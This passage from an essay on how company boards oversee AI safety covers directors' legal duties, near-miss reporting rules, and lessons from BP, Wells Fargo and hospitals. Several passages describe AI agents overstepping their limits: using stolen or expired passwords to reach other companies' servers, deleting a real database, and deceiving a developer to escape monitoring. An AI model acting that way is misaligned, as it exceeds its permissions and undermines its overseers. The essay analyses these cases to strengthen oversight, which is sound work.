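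Laster's ruling makes reporting upward part of an officer's job. Earlier law was uncertain about whether officers had to inform the directors. In 2005 a federal appeals court allowed a claim against officers of the airline Tower Air, who had allegedly done nothing when the director of safety told them about maintenance problems. But the judges were "less sure" that failing to tell the board was itself a breach.

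Officers are still liable only if they act in bad faith. Laster let the claim against Fairhurst continue partly because it is plausible that someone who harasses employees himself would ignore harassment by others. An officer who honestly misjudged a warning would have a much better defence.

### Is model safety mission-critical?

The comparison with Blue Bell is quite close for OpenAI and Anthropic. AI is their whole business, and both have published warnings that their models could cause catastrophic harm, so their directors could hardly argue that safety was a side issue. Alphabet's directors could argue this more easily because most of the company's revenue comes from advertising.

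The comparison is weaker legally. Blue Bell had to obey detailed food regulations, and Allen wrote about losses that came from breaking the law. Delaware judges have been more reluctant to hold directors liable for ordinary business risks. For example, a Delaware court dismissed a claim against Citigroup's directors over billions of dollars in losses on risky mortgages. A developer that trains a dangerous model without breaking any law might look more like Citigroup than Blue Bell.

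New AI laws are narrowing that gap, especially for process failures. Under California's SB 53, for example, the hypothetical developer's misapplied weapons test could violate the law as well as being a safety lapse, though the expired password probably would not be a violation.

### What a committee does to the claim

If a board has a safety committee that meets and receives reports, a claim that the directors failed to set up a reporting system will probably fail. Strine observed that shareholders usually lose when a company has a relevant committee, a regular protocol for reporting to the board, or outside monitors. Blue Bell's board had none of these for food safety.

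OpenAI can cite its Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic can cite its board's safety and risk committee and quarterly updates. A shareholder could object that neither arrangement clearly requires managers to report near-misses. A court would probably treat this objection like the one in General Motors, as a complaint that an existing system should have been better.

Shareholders suing the directors of OpenAI's company could counter that the committee belongs to the nonprofit and that the company's board had no comparable committee of its own. The directors would reply that the committee has authority over the company's safety decisions, that its chair attends their meetings, and that the two boards have mostly the same members. That reply seems strong, at least if managers do brief the committee.

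Directors are in a weaker legal position if their company's published rules send serious AI risks only to internal councils. They might have to produce private procedures or minutes to show that the board had its own system for monitoring those risks. It isn't enough for managers to have one, as the Blue Bell case showed.

### The near-miss that never reached the board

Suppose the hypothetical developer's board has a safety committee that meets quarterly. In March an agent tries and fails to log in to another company's server with a stolen password. An engineer notices, her team leader decides it is minor, and nobody tells the committee. In May another agent succeeds, the developer loses a great deal of money, and a shareholder sues.

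The information-systems claim fails because the committee existed and met. The red-flags claim fails because the warning from the March event went no further than the engineer and her team leader. The directors never saw it, so they could not have consciously ignored it. Neither employee is likely to be an officer, so the McDonald's ruling may not apply to them. Even the engineer's own manager would have a good defence if he honestly thought the event was trivial. Probably nobody is liable.

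The warning signs at OpenAI in May and June 2026 fit this example fairly well. Staff noticed them, but nothing public shows that any director knew about them. If the directors didn't know, the signs, however clear they look now, would not support a red-flags claim against them.

OpenAI's directors knew about the Hugging Face break-in by late July, when the company announced it. From then on they had a duty to respond, as Boeing's directors had after the Lion Air crash. OpenAI brought in outside investigators and delayed a large training run, so it would be hard to claim that the directors consciously did nothing.

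The two employees' emails about poor monitoring would make a better test of the officers' duty, because the emails reportedly went to top executives, who may well count as officers. A shareholder would say that the executives neither dealt with the warnings nor reported them to the board. The executives could answer that they considered the risk and made a business decision, which courts generally leave alone. No court has ruled on this, and in its lawsuit California accuses the company, not individual executives, of endangering the public.

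### Does the law reward ignorance?

A director who receives every near-miss report takes on a legal risk that an uninformed director avoids, because each report is a potential red flag. If she reads forty reports and does little about one that turns out to matter, a shareholder's lawyer will have a document showing that she was told. Directors may therefore think it safer to ask for less information.

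The law partly discourages directors from staying uninformed. Having no reporting system doesn't protect them, since that can itself breach their duty, and records that don't mention safety can be used against them. In *Marchand*, the lack of recorded discussion of listeria was among the shareholder's best evidence. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) stresses that boards should document their safety oversight in records they can produce when shareholders demand them. A well-advised director therefore has a reason to want safety on the agenda and in the minutes.

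Directors who respond to bad news also face much less legal risk than the objection implies. In March 2023 the Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claims against McDonald's directors, who had known about the harassment problem but had acted on it. The director with forty reports faces a serious risk of liability only if she knowingly does nothing about them.

The objection still partly holds for boards that already have a committee. They have met the basic requirement, and each further question they ask adds responsibility without much more legal protection. Minutes that record a quarterly safety briefing may protect directors almost as well as minutes that show them reviewing each alert. If directors were easier to hold liable, they might produce excessive paperwork or refuse to serve. It would be better to require managers to report near-misses, so that directors learn about them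 without having to ask.

### Public benefit corporations and the nonprofit parent

OpenAI's for-profit arm and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's stated public purpose. This duty makes it harder to dismiss safety as a distraction from profit. But only shareholders can sue to enforce it, not the other people the company affects, and they generally need to own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

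Directors also have the ordinary oversight duty, and shareholders can sue over it without that minimum holding. Because Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, anyone who buys its shares can now potentially bring a derivative suit over later failures. The Long-Term Benefit Trust also holds shares, so its trustees may be able to demand company records as shareholders, although they would probably find it easier to ask the directors they appointed.

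The nonprofit that controls OpenAI has no shareholders who could sue its directors. State attorneys general enforce its duties instead, and the conditions that those of California and Delaware set in 2025 give them more means of doing so than a charity regulator usually has. The nonprofit is also a large shareholder in the company, so it could in principle sue the company's directors for failing to stay informed. However, most of the people who would make that decision are also directors of the company.

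### Rules that require reporting

Legislators and regulators can avoid the problem of bad faith by specifying who must report what, but few have done this for near-misses. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, examined public information on how ready 24 countries were to govern advanced AI as of 31 August 2026. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. These are national arrangements, so a country could do well on this measure even if its companies' directors were told nothing about incidents or near-misses.

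Europe comes closest to giving boards an explicit role in its AI rules. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter asks signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks to a committee of the supervisory board or another suitable independent body. Someone must also provide that body with assurance, a check on whether the company's risk processes are adequate. An internal audit team might do this, with outside auditors where appropriate.

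Directors could learn a lot from that assurance. It should cover the processes for reporting near-misses, and a good auditor might find the closed ticket that nobody passed on. But it concerns whether the process is adequate, so it doesn't guarantee that directors will hear about each event. The wording also allows for a body other than the board, and its usefulness would then depend on how independent that body was.

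Under the European code, developers report serious incidents to the authorities within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The definition centres on actual harm, so a near-miss does not trigger a report, though it can be a reason for the developer to reassess its safety framework. Directors receive assurance about the system rather than these incident reports.

New York's RAISE Act is mainly about reporting to the state. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. An event that hurts nobody can count only if it is evidence of a greater risk of catastrophe. An agent deceiving its developer to escape monitoring might qualify, but the expired password almost certainly would not.

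The act does not require managers to send the same report to directors, whereas SB 53 requires them to share employees' anonymous complaints with directors every quarter. A general counsel about to notify New York of a serious incident will probably call the chair first. Still, it is odd that the law sets a deadline for notifying the state but leaves directors to depend on that call. A company could fix this with a one-sentence rule requiring managers to send the board every report they send to a regulator, at the same time or earlier.

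Illinois's SB 315 relies on audits, which are better suited to finding process failures than near-misses. An auditor can compare a safety policy with the records and discover that a required test used the wrong model, but will learn of a near-miss such as a failed login only by looking at the relevant logs or if somebody mentions it. An audit can also come long after the event. Directors should insist on seeing the full findings, whatever a statute requires the company to send to the state.

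The White House accord of September 2026 is aimed more directly at company boards. Six technology companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

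For Google and Meta, whose 2025 safety frameworks left serious AI risks to internal groups, a board committee could be a considerable change. It would give managers an obvious place to report near-misses. Each company would still need to specify in the committee's charter which events managers must report, and in the contract of any auditor it hires whether the auditor reports to the directors or to the chief executive.

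The accord might also make directors harder to sue. Strine listed a committee and an outside auditor among the things that usually defeat a claim that a board had no system. A company could set up both, tell the committee nothing about near-misses, and still leave its directors better protected than before.

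## How a board can tell whether its reports are complete

A board can read every quarterly safety report carefully and still miss the most important event of the year if the reports leave it out. Directors can find such omissions only by comparing the reports with another source, such as the original records or someone outside the reporting line. Investigators made that comparison at an oil company and a bank after serious failures, and researchers have made a rougher version of it for hospitals.

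### Injury rates at BP

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, urged BP to commission an outside review of safety at its American refineries. Former US secretary of state James Baker chaired the resulting BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007). The panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people, surveyed workers at five refineries and had technical consultants examine equipment and records. They never met BP's board, but they read seven years of annual safety reports that managers had sent to a committee of directors.

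Those reports showed injuries falling. In 2002, for example, the rate of injuries that kept people off work dropped by 20%. The panel concluded that BP had mistaken this trend for evidence that its refineries were under control. Injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls and vehicle accidents, while explosions come from problems such as corrosion, leaks and excess pressure, so a refinery's injury rate can fall while an explosion becomes more likely. Between 2002 and 2004, leaks increased at BP's Toledo refinery, and so did overdue inspections at its Whiting refinery.

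Directors could not see this because managers combined the figures as they passed them up. Each refinery reported to the refining business, which reported to a larger division, which reported to head office, and head office wrote the committee's report. Figures for individual refineries disappeared early on. Managers also told the committee in the 2002 report that they would monitor leaks and overdue inspections, but later reports gave no results for either. A director could have noticed this omission by comparing the later reports with the one from 2002.

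Managers did tell the directors about serious incidents at several refineries, and in the 2004 report they admitted "widespread tolerance of non-compliance" with basic safety rules. But the directors received these warnings alongside a reassuring headline figure.

AI developers could easily make the same mistake. A manager might truthfully tell the board that the company's chatbot refuses a growing share of harmful requests, but that is little evidence of whether the company's agents can get onto the internet during a test. Directors need separate measures for the two risks, and at least one of them must know which to ask for. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board called on BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety, the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions. OpenAI's committee has two AI researchers, which should help. But there is less agreement about the warning signs of a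 serious AI failure than about those of a refinery explosion, which engineers already knew a good deal about.

### 230 dismissals at Wells Fargo

Under pressure to meet sales targets, employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened accounts that customers had not authorised. Four independent directors later investigated, with help from a law firm that conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) presents their findings and describes in unusual detail how a number did not reach the board.

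In May 2015, after the Los Angeles City Attorney had sued the bank, the board's risk committee asked how many employees the bank had dismissed for such misconduct. A draft presentation put the figure at about 1% of the regional bank's staff over 2013 and 2014. A lawyer questioned the basis for this number, and participants on a conference call removed it. None of those the investigators interviewed could remember why. From emails, the investigators thought the most likely reason was that the division's risk officer had called the figure unreliable, although the head of internal investigations had defended it.

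The committee heard instead about 230 dismissals. That number came from one investigation, which had identified suspects using a threshold of 50 improper changes to customers' phone numbers within three months. The head of internal investigations had counted 1,229 dismissals and resignations in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014, together about eleven times as many. Directors left the meeting believing that the total was between 200 and 300, mostly in Southern California. A year later the audit committee received accurate figures for 2014 and 2015. The board learned only in September 2016, through the bank's settlements with the authorities, that about 5,300 people had lost their jobs since 2011.

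The committee had asked the right question and was highly critical of the presentation it got, but it still did not get the number, which the bank had readily available. A director could probably have gotten it by calling the head of internal investigations.

The investigators were themselves directors, and directors had a part in the failure. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, complained that, with minor exceptions, the investigators ignored the board's central role. The head of the division also declined to be interviewed, so her account is missing. These are reasons to be cautious about how the investigators divided the blame, but the dismissal figures are less of a concern because they come from the bank's own records.

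A number could disappear from a report in the same way at an AI developer. A safety team might count 60 times that agents crossed a boundary, and a manager might reply that half were false alarms. The manager could be right, but if the two sides settle the argument by deleting the number, the directors won't learn the count or that anyone disputed it. The report should give them both the count and the manager's objection.

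The comparison is also weak because an AI developer's most important warning may be a single strange event, which adds only one to the total. An accurate total would have exposed Wells Fargo's problem because it consisted of thousands of similar acts.

### Hospital chairs who overrate their hospitals

Investigators examined BP and Wells Fargo because something had gone badly wrong, but surveys of hospitals also cover boards that have had no disaster. *Hospital governance and the quality of care* (Jha and Epstein, 2010) surveyed more than 700 chairs of American hospital boards. Fewer than half rated quality of care as one of their top two priorities, and few reported any training in it. O'Reilly (2009) reports that only 44% named quality as one of the two main criteria they used to judge the chief executive. Boards of high-performing hospitals behaved very differently from those of low-performing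 ones.

Jha and colleagues later surveyed hospital board chairs in England, and 132 of 171 responded. They had more expertise in quality than their American counterparts and spent more of their time on it, but like the American chairs, they tended to greatly overestimate how well their hospitals performed.

Some board practices are associated with better results. *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety*, a review of earlier research, summarises a 2009 study of 490 American hospitals by Jiang and colleagues. Hospitals whose board meetings included a specific item on quality scored 83.2% on measures of care, compared with 78.5% for other hospitals, and had lower risk-adjusted death rates. Using a dashboard that compared internal figures with national benchmarks was also associated with better results. But results did not differ significantly when boards were told about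 corrective action after adverse events.

That last result is relevant to OpenAI, which has described briefings of this kind, in which its Safety and Security Committee heard about new controls after the Hugging Face break-in. One possible explanation for the result is that reports on repairs cover only problems managers have already recognised. Another is that hospitals with more accidents have more repairs to report, which would hide any benefit from reporting them.

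All of this evidence is correlational, so it does not show whether better boards improve hospitals or well-run hospitals attract better directors. Tsai, Jha and colleagues (2015) found such a correlation using surveys from both countries in *Hospital Board And Management Practices Are Strongly Related To Hospital Performance*. Jones, Pomeroy and colleagues (2017) noted in *How do hospital boards govern for quality improvement?* that, despite such associations, little was known about how boards go about improving care.

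The hospital evidence applies least well to AI. Researchers could tell that board chairs were too optimistic because hospitals report comparable measures of quality. AI developers have no common measure of safety, so no one could prove it if the chair of an AI developer's board were just as wrong.

### Illustration: four layers and a second channel

The percentages in this example are invented. Suppose a warning has to pass through four people before it reaches the board, roughly the number of stages in BP's reporting system. Each of them forwards 80% of the warnings they receive. The share that arrives is

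0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

So about 41% of warnings reach the directors and 59% do not, even though everyone involved passes on most of what they hear.

Suppose the company adds an independent channel, such as an anonymous line to a director, that catches 30% of all warnings. If the two routes fail independently, both miss a warning in 0.59 × 0.70 ≈ 0.41 of cases. About 59% of warnings then arrive, 18 percentage points more than before, even though the second channel is fairly poor. Removing one of the four layers instead would raise the total only to 51%.

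The total stays at 41% if the second channel catches only warnings that managers would have forwarded anyway, and rises to 71% if it catches only warnings they would have dropped. With an anonymous line, the total would probably be below 59%, because an engineer who thinks an event is too minor to mention to her team leader is unlikely to report it anonymously either.

People also forward alarming news more readily than dull news, so the figure for a fire would be higher than 41%. The figure for a near-miss would probably be lower, since a near-miss often looks dull at the time.

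### Illustration: waiting for the quarterly report

Even a warning that is certain to reach the board can arrive too late. If the board learns of warnings only through a quarterly report, a warning raised at a random time is equally likely to wait any length of time from 0 to about 91 days.

OpenAI staff noticed the first signs of trouble around 26 May 2026, and the break-in at Hugging Face began 46 days later, on 11 July. A quarterly report has about an even chance (46/91) of falling within a period that long.

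That estimate is generous because it allows no time to write the report. If staff finish the papers two weeks before directors receive them, the warning has to make a deadline within the first 32 days, and the chance drops to 35%. For a warning raised on 27 June, when a monitoring tool sounded an alert, only 14 days were left, so the chance would have been 15% even if drafting took no time.

If the warning also has to get through the four layers in the previous example, its chance of arriving within 46 days is about 21% (0.41 × 0.51). A monthly report would always arrive within 46 days, even with two weeks of drafting, but it would not make the warning more likely to get through the layers.

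### Where to set the threshold

Directors would soon stop reading if they asked to hear about everything immediately, even though doing so would avoid both problems. BP's Texas City refinery alone recorded an average of about 1,260 near-misses a year. An AI developer that runs tens of thousands of agents could produce that many odd events in a day.

Wells Fargo's audit committee had this difficulty for years. The quarterly report it received from the bank's auditors was 50 to 150 pages long and usually mentioned sales misconduct, but alongside embezzlement, expense fraud and other offences by staff. The executive overview of the committee's papers almost never mentioned sales misconduct. Managers could therefore have reported the problem to the directors without the directors learning of it.

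A high reporting threshold hides near-misses. BP classed an incident as "high potential" if its most serious probable outcome was a major incident. Between 2000 and 2002, its Whiting refinery reported ten major incidents and no high-potential ones. The refinery probably did have near-misses, but people did not recognise them or did not report them.

A workable compromise is to notify directors at once of a few kinds of event and give them counts of the rest. Managers should count all the cases before filtering them. At Wells Fargo the cases were filtered first, so directors mistook 230 cases, selected partly by that filter, for the total. If the presentation had given the full total and then explained the narrower investigation, the same filter would have done little harm.

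For AI agents, the threshold for immediate notice should depend on what the agent did, because staff often can't tell at first how much damage there is. An agent that used a password nobody had given it would meet the threshold, even if the password didn't work.

### What each remedy can catch

The table applies five remedies to the invented developer's three troubles.

| Remedy | Agent deletes a real database | Agent tries an expired password | Weapons test runs on the wrong model |
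|---|---|---|---|
| Written triggers for immediate notice | Yes, quickly | Yes, if the list covers unauthorised passwords and someone notices | Only if someone notices and admits the mistake |
| Counts of near-misses, with denominators | Perhaps, in a separate count of incidents | As one event in a total | No, unless managers also count tests done correctly |
| Internal audit reporting to the board | Yes, but later | If auditors read the alerts | **Good chance** |
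| External investigators | Yes, once the board has hired them | If it is within their scope | If it is within their scope |
| Direct sampling of logs | Probably already known | By luck, in a small sample | **Good chance**, if the sample includes test records |

Written triggers are the fastest remedy and leave managers the least room to decide that an event is minor, but they cover only events that somebody thought to list. Stelling and colleagues found that most AI developers' safety frameworks scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, so the first version of the list would probably have gaps.

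A count of near-misses means little without a denominator. Twelve in a thousand agent runs is a very different result from twelve in a million. Even with a denominator, a low ratio may mean that near-misses are being missed or not reported. BP's refineries reported between 36 near-misses per major incident (at Carson) and 1,770 (at Cherry Point), and the panel took this spread as a sign that some refineries were failing to detect or report many of theirs. Its survey supported that view. At Texas City, 47% of operators tended to agree that workers didn't bother to report minor incidents, compared with 18% at Cherry Point.

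But Cherry Point had only one major incident in six years, and a second would have halved its ratio. Texas City, where the explosion happened, recorded more near-misses than any other refinery and had the second-highest ratio. So while a low count is a good reason to ask whether people are reporting, a high count does not show that a site is safe. Managers can also explain away a rise. In its 2002 report to the committee, BP attributed a 28% increase in third-party deaths to improved reporting.

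**Internal audit** gives directors full-time help from people who already know the company. Jonas Schuett, who studies the governance of AI companies, has proposed that developers of the most advanced models set up internal audit teams that report to their boards. Such a team could catch the misapplied weapons test.

Wells Fargo's internal auditors reported to a board committee, but they missed the problem. They rated the bank's controls on sales misconduct "Effective" in 2011 and 2013, reasoning that the bank was catching and dismissing offenders. They did not interview bankers to find out why there were so many offenders. When the head of corporate security emailed senior auditors in July 2012 about a "spike in egregious Sales Integrity matters", the auditors did not follow up. An AI developer's auditors could make the same mistake by confirming that staff answer every alert within 30 minutes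 without themselves investigating why agents keep setting off alerts. A board should ask its auditors to look for causes as well as test procedures.

External investigators are good at recovering information that insiders have forgotten or would rather not discuss. Wells Fargo's investigators used emails to reconstruct the deletion of the 1% figure. Managers first saw the findings two days before publication, so they had little opportunity to soften the wording. Wells Fargo (2017) published a 110-page report, whereas OpenAI has released only a summary of WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal.

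Boards usually commission outside investigations after the damage, but these work better if the outsiders are there beforehand, as the assessors now embedded at OpenAI may be. In March 2006, the BP panel's consultants found a fault at the Whiting refinery that could have made a pressure-relief system ineffective. Nobody had been hurt. BP's own inquiry blamed staff for not recognising the hazard and not following the protocol. The panel sent its consultants back, and they found broader causes, including inadequate training.

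**Log sampling** means picking log entries at random and following each one from the first alert to the final decision. A director can do this, or an auditor working for the board. It could have found the Whiting fault without outside experts. The operators' quarterly logs had shown abnormal pressure in seven of eight safety devices for two years, but nobody acted on them. Log sampling works even if nobody thought the event was important, so it can catch warnings that both managers and a hotline would miss.

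Sampling is much better at finding repeated mistakes than single events. If staff wrongly dismiss 2% of alerts, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of those mistakes. If staff make only one important mistake in 3,000 alerts, the same sample has a 5% chance of including it. It would therefore make sense to sample most heavily from alerts that staff investigated and decided did not require them to stop, like the one at OpenAI on 27 June.

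A board that could adopt only two of these remedies should probably choose written triggers and log sampling. Triggers are fast but depend on staff recognising the event. Sampling can find events that staff didn't recognise, though more slowly, and over time it would show directors whether staff were using the triggers properly.

### Cost, confidentiality and interference

A small audit team would be a modest expense for a large developer. It would probably cost less in a year than OpenAI was spending each month to review its agents' past activity.

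The demand on staff time is a more serious problem. The BP panel found that head office had overloaded refinery staff with well-intentioned initiatives, which may have made process safety worse. An engineer who has to fill in a form for directors has less time to repair the test environment. This is a reason to prefer remedies that use existing records over ones that require new paperwork.

Confidentiality is also a fair concern, because an AI developer's logs may contain customers' data, unfixed security flaws and details of dangerous capabilities, and each extra reader makes a leak more likely. To reduce that risk, directors can read samples on the company's premises after an auditor has removed customers' details. Staff may also write less frankly once they know that directors may read their notes, and this is harder to prevent. The BP panel dealt with a similar problem by interviewing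 hourly workers without company lawyers or union representatives present and promising not to share the substance of those interviews with BP. An AI developer's board could let its auditors report what they learn without naming their sources.

The remaining objection is that directors who read alerts will start telling engineers what to do. The engineers would then have two sets of bosses, and the directors could no longer judge a decision independently because they had helped to make it. A simple rule would prevent most of this: directors may see any record and question anyone, but must give any instructions through the chief executive.

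Directors can also go wrong by holding back. By October 2015 Wells Fargo's board had substantial doubts about the head of the division responsible for the false accounts. In December two directors told the chief executive that the division head could no longer lead it effectively. She stayed until the end of July 2016, and the directors who investigated concluded that the board should have pushed harder for her removal. Failures of care at England's Mid Staffordshire hospital trust raised the concern that boards relied on outside checks and audits at the expense of wider questions about patients, according to *Hospital board oversight of quality and safety*. A director who finds a wrongly closed alert in a sample should leave the technical repair to the engineers but keep asking about it until someone can show her that the repair worked.
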